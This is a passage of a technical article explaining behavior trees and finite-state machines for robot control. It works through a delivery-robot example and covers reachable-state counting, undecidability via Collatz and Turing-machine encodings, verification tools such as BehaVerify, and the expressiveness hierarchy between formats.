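# Behavior trees and finite-state machines as bounded plan formats for robots and agents

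## How behavior trees and finite-state machines work

Behavior trees and finite-state machines are formats for specifying what a robot, game character or software agent should do in each situation. The tree or machine selects which skill to run, such as driving to a door or closing a gripper, and when to switch to another. The skills themselves are implemented in separate code. In both formats, the author defines the possible decisions in advance. If the plan also has finite memory, a person or program can in principle list every state it can reach and check each one before the robot moves.

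Finite-state machines are the older format and are used throughout computer science. Behavior trees originated in computer games in the 2000s, and many mobile robots now use them.

### Finite-state machines

A finite-state machine is in exactly one of finitely many states at a time. Every state carries an action, and listed transitions lead from one state to another when a certain input arrives. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, define it by six items: a finite set Q of states, an initial state q₀, a finite set Σ of inputs, a finite set A of actions, a transition function δ that takes an input and the current state and gives the next state, and an output function ℓ that gives each state its action. A machine of this kind, with the action attached to the state, is a Moore machine. (A Mealy machine attaches the output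 to the transition instead.)

The machine starts in state q₀. A new input may trigger a transition out of the current state. If the same input also triggers a transition out of the new state, the machine takes that one too, and so on until it reaches a state where the input triggers no transition. It then performs that state's action until the next input. The current state is the machine's only memory of earlier inputs.

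Biggar and colleagues define an input as one combination of values for a finite set of true-or-false variables, such as "door open" or "wall ahead", so n variables give 2ⁿ inputs. Separate code first processes the raw sensor data, including images and position estimates, and the machine takes the results as given. If "door open" is wrongly set to true while the door is shut, the machine will make the right move for an open door.

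Large finite-state machines usually have a hierarchy, in which a state can contain other states. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) calls a state that contains others a superstate. One transition out of a superstate replaces a separate transition out of every state inside it.

### Behavior trees

A behavior tree arranges decisions as a tree of nodes. The end nodes, or leaves, either test a condition or perform an action, and the control nodes above them determine which leaf runs. At short intervals, the program evaluates the tree from the root. Each evaluation is called a tick, and ROS's *Terminology* compares it to calling a function once. (ROS, the Robot Operating System, is open-source software widely used in robotics.) Every node that the tick reaches returns one of three values to its parent: success if it has achieved its goal, failure if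 it cannot, and running if it has not finished.

A condition leaf ("is the gripper open?") returns success or failure, never running. An action leaf sends a command to the rest of the robot. During a long action, such as driving across a building, the leaf immediately returns running on each tick so that the rest of the tree doesn't have to wait.

Behavior trees rely mainly on two control nodes, the sequence and the fallback, which some libraries call a selector. A sequence ticks its children from left to right until one returns failure or running, then passes that value up to its parent. A fallback works the same way, except that it stops at the first child that returns success or running. Designers use sequences for steps that depend on one another, and fallbacks for alternatives in order of preference.

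| Node | Success | Failure | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | the fact holds | the fact does not hold | never |
| Action | on completion | completion is impossible | while under way |
| Sequence | all children succeed | a child fails | a child is running |
| Fallback | a child succeeds | all children fail | a child is running |
| Parallel (threshold M of N children) | at least M succeed | more than N − M fail | otherwise |
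| Decorator (one child) | by its own rule | by its own rule | by its own rule |

A parallel node ticks all its children within the same tick and counts the results. With three children and a threshold of two, it succeeds once two have succeeded and fails once two have failed, because two successes are then impossible. Despite the name, most software ticks the children one after another, as Robohub's *Introduction to behavior trees* (2021) points out.

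A decorator has a single child and changes either the child's return value or when the child is ticked. Colledanchise and Ögren give three examples. The first swaps success and failure. The second returns failure without ticking the child again once it has failed N times. The third stops a child that is still running after T seconds. According to ROS's *py_trees.composites module*, the documentation of the Python library PyTrees, developers can build almost any behavior from sequences, selectors and parallels alone.

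The format's ability to react depends on the value "running". Iovino, Scukins and colleagues (2020) report in *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* that the earliest versions had only success and failure. Without "running", the program must finish an action before it evaluates anything else, so the robot finishes the shelf before it responds to a fire alarm. With "running", the program tests the conditions again at each regular tick, and an urgent branch can interrupt an action.

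When a behavior tree abandons a running action, something has to stop that action. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2024) notes that existing definitions often leave this to the software, and it specifies the procedure. If a sequence or fallback without memory stops at one child, it sends a halt signal to every later child that is still active. The tree then blocks until the action has stopped. The paper assumes that this takes less than one tick period, which is more plausible for a database query than for a heavy arm in mid-swing. Formal treatments often make other simplifications as well. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which presents a verification tool for behavior trees, assumes that nodes return instantly and that the surroundings change only between ticks.

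Starting again from the root causes trouble when the agent can't later check that it finished a step. Iovino and colleagues describe an agent that follows a path of waypoints. The agent uses its distance from the first waypoint to check whether it has reached it, so the check fails again as soon as it sets off for the second. The usual remedy is a memory node, a sequence or fallback that stores which children have finished and skips them on later ticks. The memory clears when the node as a whole succeeds or fails. Colledanchise and Ögren regard memory nodes as only a convenience, since a tree without them can do the same with extra conditions. But those conditions have to read a stored variable, so the tree still relies on memory, stored outside its nodes.

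Behavior trees store variables in a blackboard, a table of named values that the nodes share and that persists between ticks. In Robohub's example, a robot searches a home for an object. One leaf takes the next location from a queue and writes it to the blackboard, and the navigation leaf reads it from there. The tree's designer can then use one subtree for twenty rooms instead of copying it for each room.

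A behavior tree that uses neither memory nodes nor remembered blackboard values is a pure tree, and its action depends only on the current input. Biggar and colleagues use a function f to map the whole history of inputs x₀, …, xₙ to an action. For a pure tree, there is a function r of one input such that f(x₀, …, xₙ) = r(xₙ). A finite-state machine in general has no such r, because its state can depend on earlier inputs.

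### A delivery robot in both formats

Take a robot that fetches parcels from a depot and delivers them, and that has to recharge when its battery runs low. It has two true-or-false inputs, "battery low" and "holding parcel", and three actions. Its behavior tree is a fallback over two sequences, and none of its control nodes has memory:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── battery low?          (condition)
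│   └── recharge              (action)
└── Sequence
    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── holding parcel?   (condition)
    │   └── fetch parcel      (action)
    └── deliver               (action)
```

The charging branch comes first, so it has priority. The inner fallback in the parcel branch is meant to ensure that the robot has a parcel. If the robot already holds one, the condition succeeds and the tick never reaches "fetch parcel". The table shows three ticks at different times in a working day. A dash means the tick did not reach the leaf.

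| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | battery fine, no parcel | battery fine, parcel held | battery low, parcel held |
| battery low? | failure | failure | success |
| recharge | – | – | running |
| holding parcel? | failure | success | – |
| fetch parcel | running | – | – |
| deliver | – | running | – |
| Value at the root | running | running | running |

In tick 1, the battery condition fails, so the charging sequence fails and the root fallback moves on to the parcel branch. The robot has no parcel and starts to fetch one. By tick 2, it holds the parcel and is on its way to the recipient. In tick 3, the battery condition succeeds, the tick goes to "recharge", and the root halts the delivery. The order of the branches makes the robot stop delivering when the battery runs low, without an explicit rule for that case.

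This result holds only if the root tests the battery again on each tick, and the names of the nodes can be misleading about that. Ghiorzi and colleagues compare the textbook's names with those of BehaviorTree.CPP, a C++ library that many robots use. The textbook's plain sequence and fallback are called ReactiveSequence and ReactiveFallback in the library, while the library's plain Sequence and Fallback have memory. The library's reference page, Faconti (2025), in *sequence_node.h File Reference*, confirms that once a child of a Sequence is running, the node does not tick the earlier children again. A programmer who copied the tree above from the textbook and typed Fallback at the root would get a different tick 3. The root would resume at the parcel branch without checking the battery, and the robot would drive on until it delivered the parcel or stopped in a corridor. With a plain Sequence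 in the parcel branch, the robot would also complete its trip even if it dropped the parcel on the way.

The inputs also need care. Suppose "battery low" means a charge below 20 percent. After a minute on the charger the reading is 21 percent, so the condition fails and the robot leaves, but it soon has to return. Game programmers call this dithering. One fix is to have the battery monitor turn the signal on at 20 percent and off at, say, 90. The monitor stores whether the signal is on, so the tree itself needs no memory.

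As a finite-state machine, the same robot has three states, fetch, deliver and recharge, each named after its action. It starts in fetch. Any state can follow any other, which makes six transitions:

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| fetch | deliver | battery not low, parcel held |
| fetch | recharge | battery low |
| deliver | fetch | battery not low, no parcel |
| deliver | recharge | battery low |
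| recharge | fetch | battery not low, no parcel |
| recharge | deliver | battery not low, parcel held |

In the three situations of the tick table, the machine goes through fetch, deliver and recharge, just as the tree does. Four of the rows include the condition "battery not low" because, as Colledanchise and Ögren explain, a controller checks its conditions at intervals, and two of them can become true between checks. If the transition from fetch to deliver required only a parcel, a robot that picked one up just as its battery ran low would have two possible transitions and no rule for choosing between them. In the tree, the order of the children determines which branch takes priority.

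Unlike in most machines, the next state in this table depends only on the input, not on the current state. The machine therefore makes no use of its memory, which is why a pure tree can match it. A designer could reduce the number of transitions from six to four by putting fetch and deliver into a superstate "work", with one transition to recharge and one back. Without such measures, a machine in which any of n states can follow any other has n(n − 1) transitions, or 90 for ten states. This growth is one of several considerations in choosing between the formats.

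### History and present use

Video games used state machines from early on. Sturtevant, in *Video Game AI*, describes the ghosts of *Pac-Man* (1980) as a machine with three states, in which they chase the player, scatter to their home corners, or wander about frightened. On the first level, a timer makes them scatter for seven seconds and then chase for twenty. In *Three States and a Plan*, a talk on the shooter *F.E.A.R.*, Orkin (2006) wrote that nearly every game with any artificial intelligence still used some form of state machine. In an earlier game from his studio, the state machines grew over two years of development until they threatened the stability of the project. In robotics, Colledanchise and Ögren found that most teams in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles, used state machines they had built for that event.

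Nobody knows for certain who invented the behavior tree. Iovino and colleagues attribute this to game programmers sharing ideas in blog posts and talks with little documentation, but they single out Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern for introducing sequences of behaviors that succeed or fail, and Damian Isla for his work on *Halo 2*, whose characters drew on about 50 behaviors. In *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, Isla (2005) still called the structure "a hierarchical finite state machine (HFSM) or a behavior tree", as if the two names were interchangeable. Its most common decision rule, which is close to today's fallback, was a prioritized list in which the first child that can run does so, and a child higher up the list can interrupt it on a later tick.

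Robotics adopted the format later, in two independent lines of work according to Iovino and colleagues. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used behavior trees for robots that handle objects. A team from KTH in Stockholm used them in the 2015 Amazon Picking Challenge and did best of the four teams using the same robot model. The truck maker Scania chose them for a self-driving heavy truck. By April 2020, Iovino and colleagues had found 166 papers to classify in their survey.

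The search behind that survey first returned 297 papers, some of them irrelevant because they shared only the name. Requirements engineers also use "Behavior Trees" to mean a graphical notation for recording what a system has to do. A paper on "behavior tree verification" may therefore concern either this notation or the controller that a robot evaluates many times a second. Iovino and colleagues and Serbinowska and colleagues both explicitly exclude the notation.

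Robot developers today mostly work with behavior trees through software libraries. In BehaviorTree.CPP, developers write the tree in XML and its leaves in C++. ROS's *BehaviorTree.CPP 4.6* gives robotics as the library's main use, but also recommends it for games and as a replacement for state machines. PyTrees is a similar Python library that makes it easier to change a tree while it runs. The Unreal and Unity game engines both have tools for editing behavior trees.

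The most visible user of BehaviorTree.CPP is Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2, the current generation of ROS. More than 100 companies deploy it, by Nav2's own count. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* describes the default tree, which has a navigation half and a recovery half. The navigation half computes a path and follows it. The program ticks the tree 100 times a second, but a decorator limits path planning to once a second to avoid overloading the planner. The planning leaf passes the path to the driving leaf through the blackboard. If navigation fails and clearing the relevant obstacle map does not help, the recovery half takes over. It tries one remedy at a time: clearing both obstacle maps, turning the robot a quarter turn, waiting five seconds, or backing up 30 centimetres. After each remedy that succeeds, the tree returns to navigation, up to six times. The walkthrough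 also suggests wrapping the whole tree in a fallback with a battery check that leads to a docking branch, as in the delivery robot's design.

Some recent uses leave little room for error. Serbinowska and colleagues mention behavior trees that guide the insertion of medical instruments, defend computer networks, and control a mining robot that assembles explosive charges and places them in the rock.

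### Why a list of states appeals to an approver

The person who approves such a plan may not have written it, but in both formats they can review the decisions as a list. The delivery robot has two true-or-false inputs, so there are four situations to cover. It fetches when it has no parcel and a good battery, delivers when it has a parcel and a good battery, and recharges when the battery is low, with or without a parcel. An approver can read these rules without knowing any C++ and object to one of them, for example by asking whether the robot should turn back for the charger when it is two metres from the recipient.

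A fuller list also includes the values that the actions can return, which helps a designer find an easily overlooked case before running the robot. Suppose the battery is low and "recharge" returns failure, perhaps because another robot occupies the charger. The charging sequence then fails, so the root fallback tries its next child, and the robot resumes its deliveries on a low battery. The state machine would instead stay in recharge. Neither response is obviously what the operator wants, and a third action such as "stop and call for help" would be better than both.

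Practitioners have valued this for a long time. Isla counted "mental bandwidth" among the costs of complexity because developers lose control of a system once they can no longer reason about it. Orkin, while arguing for automatic planning, granted that a state machine specifies exactly how a character behaves in every situation. Biggar and colleagues call a format readable when its visual structure corresponds closely to the behavior it produces, and they consider behavior trees readable as long as the author does not rely too heavily on stored variables. Nav2's *Behavior Trees* similarly says that formal analysis is possible because the application's logic is in one place, the tree, and not in the separate programs that plan and drive.

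The approver reads a list of choices between actions. The list doesn't show how "deliver" gets around a child in the corridor. The author decides how much goes into the tree and how much stays inside the leaves, which determines how useful the list is to the approver. Serbinowska and colleagues note that one could reduce an entire behavior tree to a single action. The list would then have one line, and approving it would be meaningless because it would show none of the choices made inside that action.

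The list of possible situations can also become too long for a person to read. Two true-or-false inputs give four situations, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million, not counting memory nodes or the blackboard. Well before the list reaches a million, a program has to read it instead, and the program can only finish if the list is finite.

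## Keeping the number of reachable states finite

A delivery robot may run for years, so nobody can check its plan by following a run to the end. But the plan's author can limit the number of reachable states, which are the states a run can get to from the starting state.

### One tick ends, but ticking goes on

The size of the tree limits the work in each tick. Serbinowska and colleagues, in their paper on the BehaVerify tool, describe a tick as a loop-free computation in which each node runs at most once, in an order set by the tree. The delivery robot's tree has nine nodes, so at most nine nodes run before the root returns a value. The next tick then begins, and the format doesn't specify when the ticks stop.

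The robot's two true-or-false inputs allow four situations, so in any five ticks the robot must be in the same situation at least twice. A program that has already followed every possible continuation from a situation doesn't have to follow them again, so it can finish checking even though the robot's run never ends.

Some library nodes break the rule of one run per tick. The retry decorator in BehaviorTree.CPP, whose source code ROS publishes as *retry_node.cpp*, contains a loop. When the child fails, the decorator can tick it again within the same tick, until the child succeeds or the attempts run out. It returns "running" between attempts only if it has a wake-up signal, which it uses to request another tick. According to the header file, also published by ROS, setting the number of attempts to −1 makes the loop infinite. With that setting and no wake-up signal, a child that always fails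 at once would keep the tick from ever ending. PickNik, a robotics software company, offers a replacement for the library's similar Repeat decorator that runs the child at most once per tick. The company's documentation describes the original decorator as a violation of the tick model.

### From a tree to a finite-state machine

Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees*, work out exactly when a tree with a blackboard is equivalent to a finite-state machine. Their example is a five-node tree with one blackboard variable, a positive integer x. The tree halves x if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one.

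```
Fallback (a)
├── Sequence (b)
│   ├── x is even?     (c, condition)
│   └── x := x / 2     (d, action)
└── x := 3x + 1        (e, action)
```

The table shows the first two ticks from x = 6, step by step. A node is active when the tick has reached it or returned to it from a child. A dash means the active node has not finished.

| Step | Tick 1: active node | Returns | x | Tick 2: active node | Returns | x |
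|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | – | 6 | a | – | 3 |
| 2 | b | – | 6 | b | – | 3 |
| 3 | c | success | 6 | c | failure | 3 |
| 4 | b | – | 6 | b | failure | 3 |
| 5 | d | success | 3 | a | – | 3 |
| 6 | b | success | 3 | e | success | 10 |
| 7 | a | success | 3 | a | success | 10 |

To continue from any row, a program needs to know three things: which node is active, what status each node has, and what is on the blackboard. The status is success, failure, running or "invalid", which means that the node has not yet returned a value in this tick. The translation treats each combination of the three as one state of a new machine:

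1. List all combinations. A tree with k nodes and a blackboard with B possible values has k × 4ᵏ × B of them.
2. Number the combinations from zero. Each number is a state of the machine.
3. For each combination and each possible input, look up where the tree can go next, and add a transition to each of those states. There can be several if a leaf may choose between values.
4. Start the machine in the combination with the root active, every node invalid and the blackboard at its initial value.

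The list in step 1 ends only if the blackboard is finite, and step 3 ends only if the inputs are finite. If x can only take values from 0 to 99, the five-node tree has 5 × 4⁵ × 100 = 512,000 combinations. Most of them never occur. For example, the tree can't be testing whether x is even after the root has succeeded. Only about a dozen of the 5,120 combinations of active node and statuses occur. The translation only needs a finite upper limit on the number of combinations.

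Biggar and colleagues had already shown that a tree that can freely read and write a finite blackboard is as powerful as a finite-state machine. The 2024 paper extends this analysis to infinite blackboards.

### A five-node tree without a known bound

Suppose x can be any positive integer. If x starts at 6, it takes nine different values, in the order 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and then repeats 4, 2, 1 forever. From every starting value below 27, x never exceeds 160. From 27, it climbs to 9,232, and the tree takes 111 ticks to bring it down to 1. A limit of 1,000, set after testing starting values 1 to 26, would therefore be too low for 27.

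The Collatz conjecture is that x reaches 1 from every starting value. *Up or down by half* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports that computers have confirmed it for all starting values below 2⁷¹, but that nobody has proved it. A run that never repeats a value must grow without limit, so the tree has finitely many reachable states from a given start exactly when x doesn't grow without limit. Whether this holds for every start is an open problem. *Up or down at every integer* (Vasilyev, 2026) measures how far the rule is from similar rules whose behavior mathematicians can prove. The smallest regular change found in that paper that guarantees x ends in the final cycle reverses the direction of the step for 4.3 percent of all integers.

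The difficulty comes from the unlimited range of x, which the number of nodes doesn't reflect. The tree has only one condition and two actions, so a reviewer could easily think it harmless.

### Simulating a Turing machine

With two unlimited integers, a behavior tree can compute anything that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding one of n symbols, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. A finite list of rules tells it what to do for each combination of its internal state and the symbol under the head. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuild these parts on a blackboard:

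1. Treat the symbols as digits, so that the whole tape becomes one integer T in base n.
2. Store the position of the head as a second integer h. Neither T nor h has an upper limit.
3. Store the internal state as a third integer. This one has a limit, because the machine has finitely many internal states.
4. Turn each rule into a subtree of three nodes: a sequence, a condition that tests the internal state and the current symbol, and an action that writes the new symbol, changes the internal state and moves the head.
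5. Put all the subtrees under one fallback.

On each tick, the fallback tries the rules in order. At most one rule's condition can hold, and that rule's action carries out one step of the machine. If no condition holds, the fallback returns failure and the machine has halted.

The leaves compute the symbol under the head as ⌊T / nʰ⌋ mod n, and to replace symbol s with s′, the action adds (s′ − s) × nʰ to T. With ten symbols, the tape is an ordinary decimal number. If T = 472 and h = 1, counting positions from zero at the right, the symbol under the head is 7. To write a 5, the action adds (5 − 7) × 10, which makes T = 452, and a move to the left raises h to 2. A machine with five internal states and two symbols has at most ten rules, so its tree needs at most 31 nodes.

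Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will halt. It follows that no program can decide, for every behavior tree with unlimited integers, whether the tree will ever reach a given state, such as one in which a saw runs with its guard open. The difficulty also extends beyond trees built to imitate computers. Vasilyev notes that John Conway, and also Stuart Kurtz and Janos Simon, proved that natural questions about generalized Collatz rules are undecidable.

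A program may still settle the question for a particular tree. BehaVerify accepts unbounded integers and real numbers, but its usual method requires finite ranges. This method passes the tree to the model checker nuXmv, which explores all reachable states and either confirms a property or returns a run that violates it. Serbinowska and colleagues explain in the BehaVerify paper that unbounded variables require other nuXmv commands, which support fewer kinds of property.

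An author who wants a checkable plan needs variables whose ranges are small as well as finite. Every tree on a real computer has a finite number of states because the computer's memory is finite, but a single 64-bit integer has about 18 quintillion possible values.

### Counting the delivery robot's states

The delivery robot shows how small they can be. Its designer can keep the memory of charging in the tree instead of in the battery monitor, as a "charging" bit on the blackboard. The tree needs the bit because a half-full battery alone doesn't show whether the robot should stay on the charger. An extra leaf updates the bit at the start of every tick, and the charging branch now tests the bit instead of the battery:

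```
Sequence
├── update charging           (action)
└── Fallback
    ├── Sequence
    │   ├── charging?         (condition)
    │   └── recharge          (action)
    └── Sequence
        ├── Fallback
        │   ├── holding parcel?   (condition)
        │   └── fetch parcel      (action)
        └── deliver               (action)
```

The new leaf uses the monitor's thresholds. It turns the bit on when the battery is below 20 percent, turns it off at 90 percent or more, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It always returns success. With these thresholds, the tree needs only three battery bands (low, middle and high). Two parcel values and two bit values bring the total to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

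All 12 can occur at the start of a tick. The battery may just have dropped into the low band while the bit is still off, or risen into the high band while it is still on. By the time the tree chooses an action, the first leaf has corrected the bit. This rules out "low and off" and "high and on", each with and without a parcel, and leaves eight states:

| Battery | Charging bit | Action without parcel | Action with parcel |
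|---|---|---|---|
| low | on | recharge | recharge |
| middle | on | recharge | recharge |
| middle | off | fetch | deliver |
| high | off | fetch | deliver |

An approver who requires that "the bit is on whenever the battery is low" has to specify which moment in the tick this refers to. The statement is true each time the tree chooses an action, but false at the start of some ticks.

Storing the charge in bands also reduces the number of combinations. If the designer stored it as a whole percentage from 0 to 100, there would be 101 × 2 × 2 = 404 combinations, and the robot would still choose the same actions.

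### How the counts multiply

Each new variable multiplies the number of combinations by the number of values it can take. If the delivery robot serves 20 rooms and stores its current destination, the 12 combinations become 240. If it also stores one bit for each room, recording whether it has delivered there today, the 240 is multiplied by 2²⁰, giving more than 250 million. This growth is known as state explosion.

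Running parts in parallel also multiplies the number of states. Suppose an arm task and a driving task each have five stages. If the robot does one after the other, it passes through ten stages. If a parallel node runs both at once, any arm stage can coincide with any driving stage, which makes 25 combinations. Ten delivery robots with eight states each have 8¹⁰, or more than a billion, joint states.

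A plan's list of variables is a better guide to how hard it will be to check than the size of its diagram. Serbinowska and colleagues enlarged the tree and the blackboard in separate experiments. In the first, the tree grew to 20,000 nodes but had only 19,996 reachable states, because its main variable was a single counter. In the second, the tree stayed the same while the
square grid a robot crosses to reach three goals, one after another, grew. There were about 2¹⁹ reachable states (half a million) on an 18 × 18 grid and about 2²² (four million) on a 30 × 30 grid. On the larger grid, the positions of the robot and the goal alone account for 30⁴ = 810,000 combinations. These counts leave out the steps within a tick, which an efficient encoding can skip.

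Memory nodes also add states, although no variable for them appears on the blackboard. A memory sequence with five children has to store which child to resume, and the number of possible combinations multiplies when a tree has several such nodes. In the BehaVerify paper, Serbinowska and colleagues recreated a published drone controller that relied on memory nodes, then rewrote it to keep the necessary information on the blackboard. The rewrite reduced the number of reachable states from about 7.5 million to about 95,000.

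Multiplying the ranges gives only an upper limit on the number of reachable states, and that limit can be far too high. For the first drone tree, the product is about three quadrillion, hundreds of millions of times the number of states the drone can reach. A large product is therefore a reason to count the reachable states with a model checker before giving up on the design.

### A procedure for authors

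To keep a plan bounded, an author can start by listing everything that persists between ticks. This includes the blackboard, memory nodes, counters and timers in decorators, and variables in the leaves' code, which are easy to miss because the tree doesn't show them.

Each item on the list needs a finite range, no larger than the decisions require. For example, a destination can be one of 20 named rooms instead of free text. A common mistake is to store a tick counter on the blackboard to measure time. At 100 ticks a second, a five-minute wait takes 30,000 ticks, so the counter would multiply the number of states by about 30,000. A timer outside the tree that reports only whether the time is up would double it.

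The author also has to decide what happens at the end of a range. In BehaVerify's drone example, the coordinates run from 0 to 19 and the model clips them, so a drone at 19 that tries to fly further east stays where it is. Clipping makes sense at a wall, but in the Collatz tree it would silently produce a different sequence. There, it would be better for the action to return failure when the result exceeds the limit.

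Retries need a limit and a fallback for when the robot reaches it. If another robot may be occupying the charger, the tree's author can add a counter of failed attempts that runs from 0 to 3. The "recharge" leaf raises the counter after each failure, "update charging" resets it when the bit goes off, and at three the tree switches to "stop and call for help". The counter is always zero while the bit is off, so the eight states become at most 4 × 4 + 4 = 20. The tree also needs to wait between attempts. If "recharge" fails immediately and the tree ticks 100 times a second, the robot will use up all three attempts within 30 milliseconds, before the other robot has moved.

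The last step is to write down which variables each leaf may change:

| Leaf | May write |
|---|---|
| update charging | charging bit; failed attempts (reset to 0) |
| recharge | failed attempts (add 1, up to 3) |
| fetch parcel, deliver, call for help | nothing |
| all conditions | nothing |

A reviewer can now confirm that the counter stays between 0 and 3 by reading the code of two leaves instead of all of them. If a programmer later lets "deliver" change the counter as well, the reviewer can see that this violates the list.

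### What the libraries enforce

BehaVerify's input language covers most of this procedure. Every variable is declared as a Boolean, one of a list of named values, or an integer within a range, and every action lists the variables it writes. The two libraries robot developers use most are less strict.

In PyTrees, a leaf normally uses the blackboard through a client, which must register for each variable it reads or writes. PyTrees' *py_trees.blackboard module* states that a write without registration raises an error, and that a client can reserve a variable so that no other client may write to it. The same page explains that registration is more for tracking who uses what than for controlling permissions, and it documents functions that bypass the checks for debugging tools. Variables can hold values of any type and have no set range. One sample leaf on the page adds one to a noodle count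 on each tick and succeeds once the count passes five. The count starts at three and never goes above six, but a reviewer has to work out that limit from the code. PyTrees' *Ports (Experimental)* describes an experimental addition that has each node declare its inputs and outputs and checks their types while the tree runs.

According to a tutorial published by ROS, BehaviorTree.CPP requires every node that uses ports, which are its named inputs and outputs, to declare them. The library's blackboard code, also published by ROS, fixes the type of an entry once a node has declared it and rejects numbers that don't fit, such as 300 in an 8-bit entry. But an 8-bit entry, the smallest available for numbers, still has 256 possible values, and the counter of failed attempts needs only four.

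| | PyTrees | BehaviorTree.CPP | BehaVerify's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared writes | by registration, which debugging functions bypass | by ports | by a list in each action |
| Type | any; checked only with experimental ports | fixed once declared | declared for every variable |
| Range | none | that of the number type | chosen by the author |

Both libraries thus leave it to the author to keep each variable within its range. One practical way is to write a small function for each variable that rejects values outside its range, and to have every leaf set the variable through that function. A reviewer can then search the code for writes that bypass these functions.

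## What tasks these formats cannot express

Limiting a plan's memory makes the plan easier to check but rules out some tasks. A plan that stores nothing can't do a task in which the right action depends on earlier events. A plan with finite memory can, unless the task requires it to keep track of an unlimited amount of information.

### A hierarchy of formats

To compare formats, Biggar and colleagues disregard what a plan looks like and consider only which action it selects after each possible history of inputs. One format is more expressive than another if it can produce all of the other's behaviors and at least one more. The inputs and actions stay fixed, so a plan can't gain an advantage from an extra sensor. The formats fall into three levels, from least to most expressive:

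| Formats | What the action can depend on |
|---|---|
| Pure trees, decision trees, lists of condition–action rules | the current input |
| Trees with memory nodes but no stored variables | also which children have finished |
| Trees with a finite stored variable, finite-state machines | also any one of finitely many stored values |

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A rule list performs the action of the first rule whose condition holds.

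Pure trees can express any controller r whose action depends only on the current input. The number of possible inputs is finite, so a designer can write one rule for each, such as "if the input is y₁, do r(y₁)". Each rule becomes a sequence of one condition and one action, and a fallback holds all the sequences. This proves that a suitable tree exists, but if the input consists of 20 true-or-false values, the tree built this way would have more than a million rules.

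A finite-state machine can reproduce the behavior of a pure behavior tree, which chooses its action from the current input alone. The machine needs one state per action, and every input must lead to the right state whatever state the machine is in. A pure tree cannot reproduce every finite-state machine. For example, a machine with two states, "idle" and "alarm", might move to "alarm" when it detects smoke and stay there. On the input "no smoke", this machine is idle before the fire and sounds the alarm afterwards, but a pure tree has to do the same thing both times.

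A behavior tree can imitate any finite-state machine once it has a stored variable. For a machine with n states, the variable has n values and holds the number of the current state. Each state gets a subtree that tests the variable, performs the state's action and writes the number of the next state. Conversely, a machine can represent a variable with m values by splitting each of its states into m. Trees with a finite variable and finite-state machines are therefore equally expressive.

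### Charge until full

The delivery robot shows where pure trees fail. It should start charging when its battery falls below 20 percent and continue until it reaches 90. Suppose it holds a parcel the whole time, and compare two histories:

| Battery so far | Current input | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| low, then middle | middle, parcel held | recharge |
| high, then middle | middle, parcel held | deliver |

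A pure tree chooses its action from the current input alone, so the same input always produces the same action. In this task, a robot that is holding a parcel and has a mid-level battery must sometimes recharge and sometimes deliver, so no pure tree can perform the task, however the designer arranges its nodes. A more precise battery reading doesn't help, because the robot passes through 50 percent both while charging and while discharging.

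One bit of memory is enough, as in the tree with the "charging" bit. The three-state machine from the delivery example also works after a change to two of its six transitions:

| From | To | Old condition | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| recharge | fetch | battery not low, no parcel | battery high, no parcel |
| recharge | deliver | battery not low, parcel held | battery high, parcel held |

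In the middle band, the machine now stays in "recharge" if it is already there but does not enter it from another state.

A single memory node can store the bit too:

```
Fallback (no memory)
├── Sequence (with memory)
│   ├── battery low?      (condition)
│   └── recharge          (action, running until 90 percent)
└── parcel branch, as before
```

Once "battery low?" has succeeded, the sequence skips it and ticks only "recharge". When the battery reaches 90 percent, "recharge" succeeds, the memory clears, and the robot returns to its parcels on the next tick. The memory also clears if "recharge" fails. If the charger loses power with the battery at 50 percent, this robot goes back to work until the battery is low again. The robot with the charging bit instead tries to recharge again on the next tick.

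### Could a sensor replace the bit?

Suppose the robot has a sensor that detects whether it is docked at the charger. A pure tree could then recharge in the middle band when docked and deliver when not. This doesn't contradict the proof, which holds for a fixed set of inputs, and the sensor adds one. But it only works if "docked" is true exactly when the charging bit would be on:

| Situation in the middle band | Charging bit | Docked | Result with the sensor |
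|---|---|---|---|
| Charging, on the way up | on | yes | correct |
| Delivering, on the way down | off | no | correct |
| Driving to the charger, reading wavers from 19 to 20 percent | on | no | turns back to deliver |
| Someone pushes the robot off the charger at 50 percent | on | no | leaves to deliver |
| Robot starts its shift parked on the charger at 60 percent | off | yes | charges before working |

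The operator may accept the last two, but the third brings back the dithering the bit was meant to prevent. In general, a sensor can replace memory when the surroundings reliably store the same information.

An assumption about the environment can also remove the need for memory. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) adds recharging to a robot's manipulation task when the battery is below 20 percent, but assumes that the battery fills instantly, for example because an operator swaps it. The charge therefore never rises through intermediate levels, and the tree doesn't need to remember that the robot was charging. The paper notes that gradual charging could require a different subtree.

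### How far memory nodes reach

Memory nodes can handle charging until full, but Biggar and colleagues prove that they can't replace every state machine. This holds even if the tree can also use a decorator with "eternal memory", which returns success forever once its child has succeeded. Their counterexample is an abstract three-state machine that could describe a robot fastening panels. The robot refills its screw magazine, moves to a hole and drives in a screw. If the screw goes in, the robot moves to the next hole, and if not, it refills. If a move fails, it keeps trying to move.

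The table shows six inputs. Each input lists the value that every action would return at that moment, and the last column shows the action the machine selects.

| Step | Refill | Move | Drive screw | Machine selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | running | running | running | refill |
| 2 | success | running | running | move |
| 3 | running | success | running | drive screw |
| 4 | running | failure | success | move |
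| 5 | running | success | running | drive screw |
| 6 | running | running | failure | refill |

Suppose a tree with these kinds of memory, but no stored variables, could match the machine. Repeat the six steps many times:

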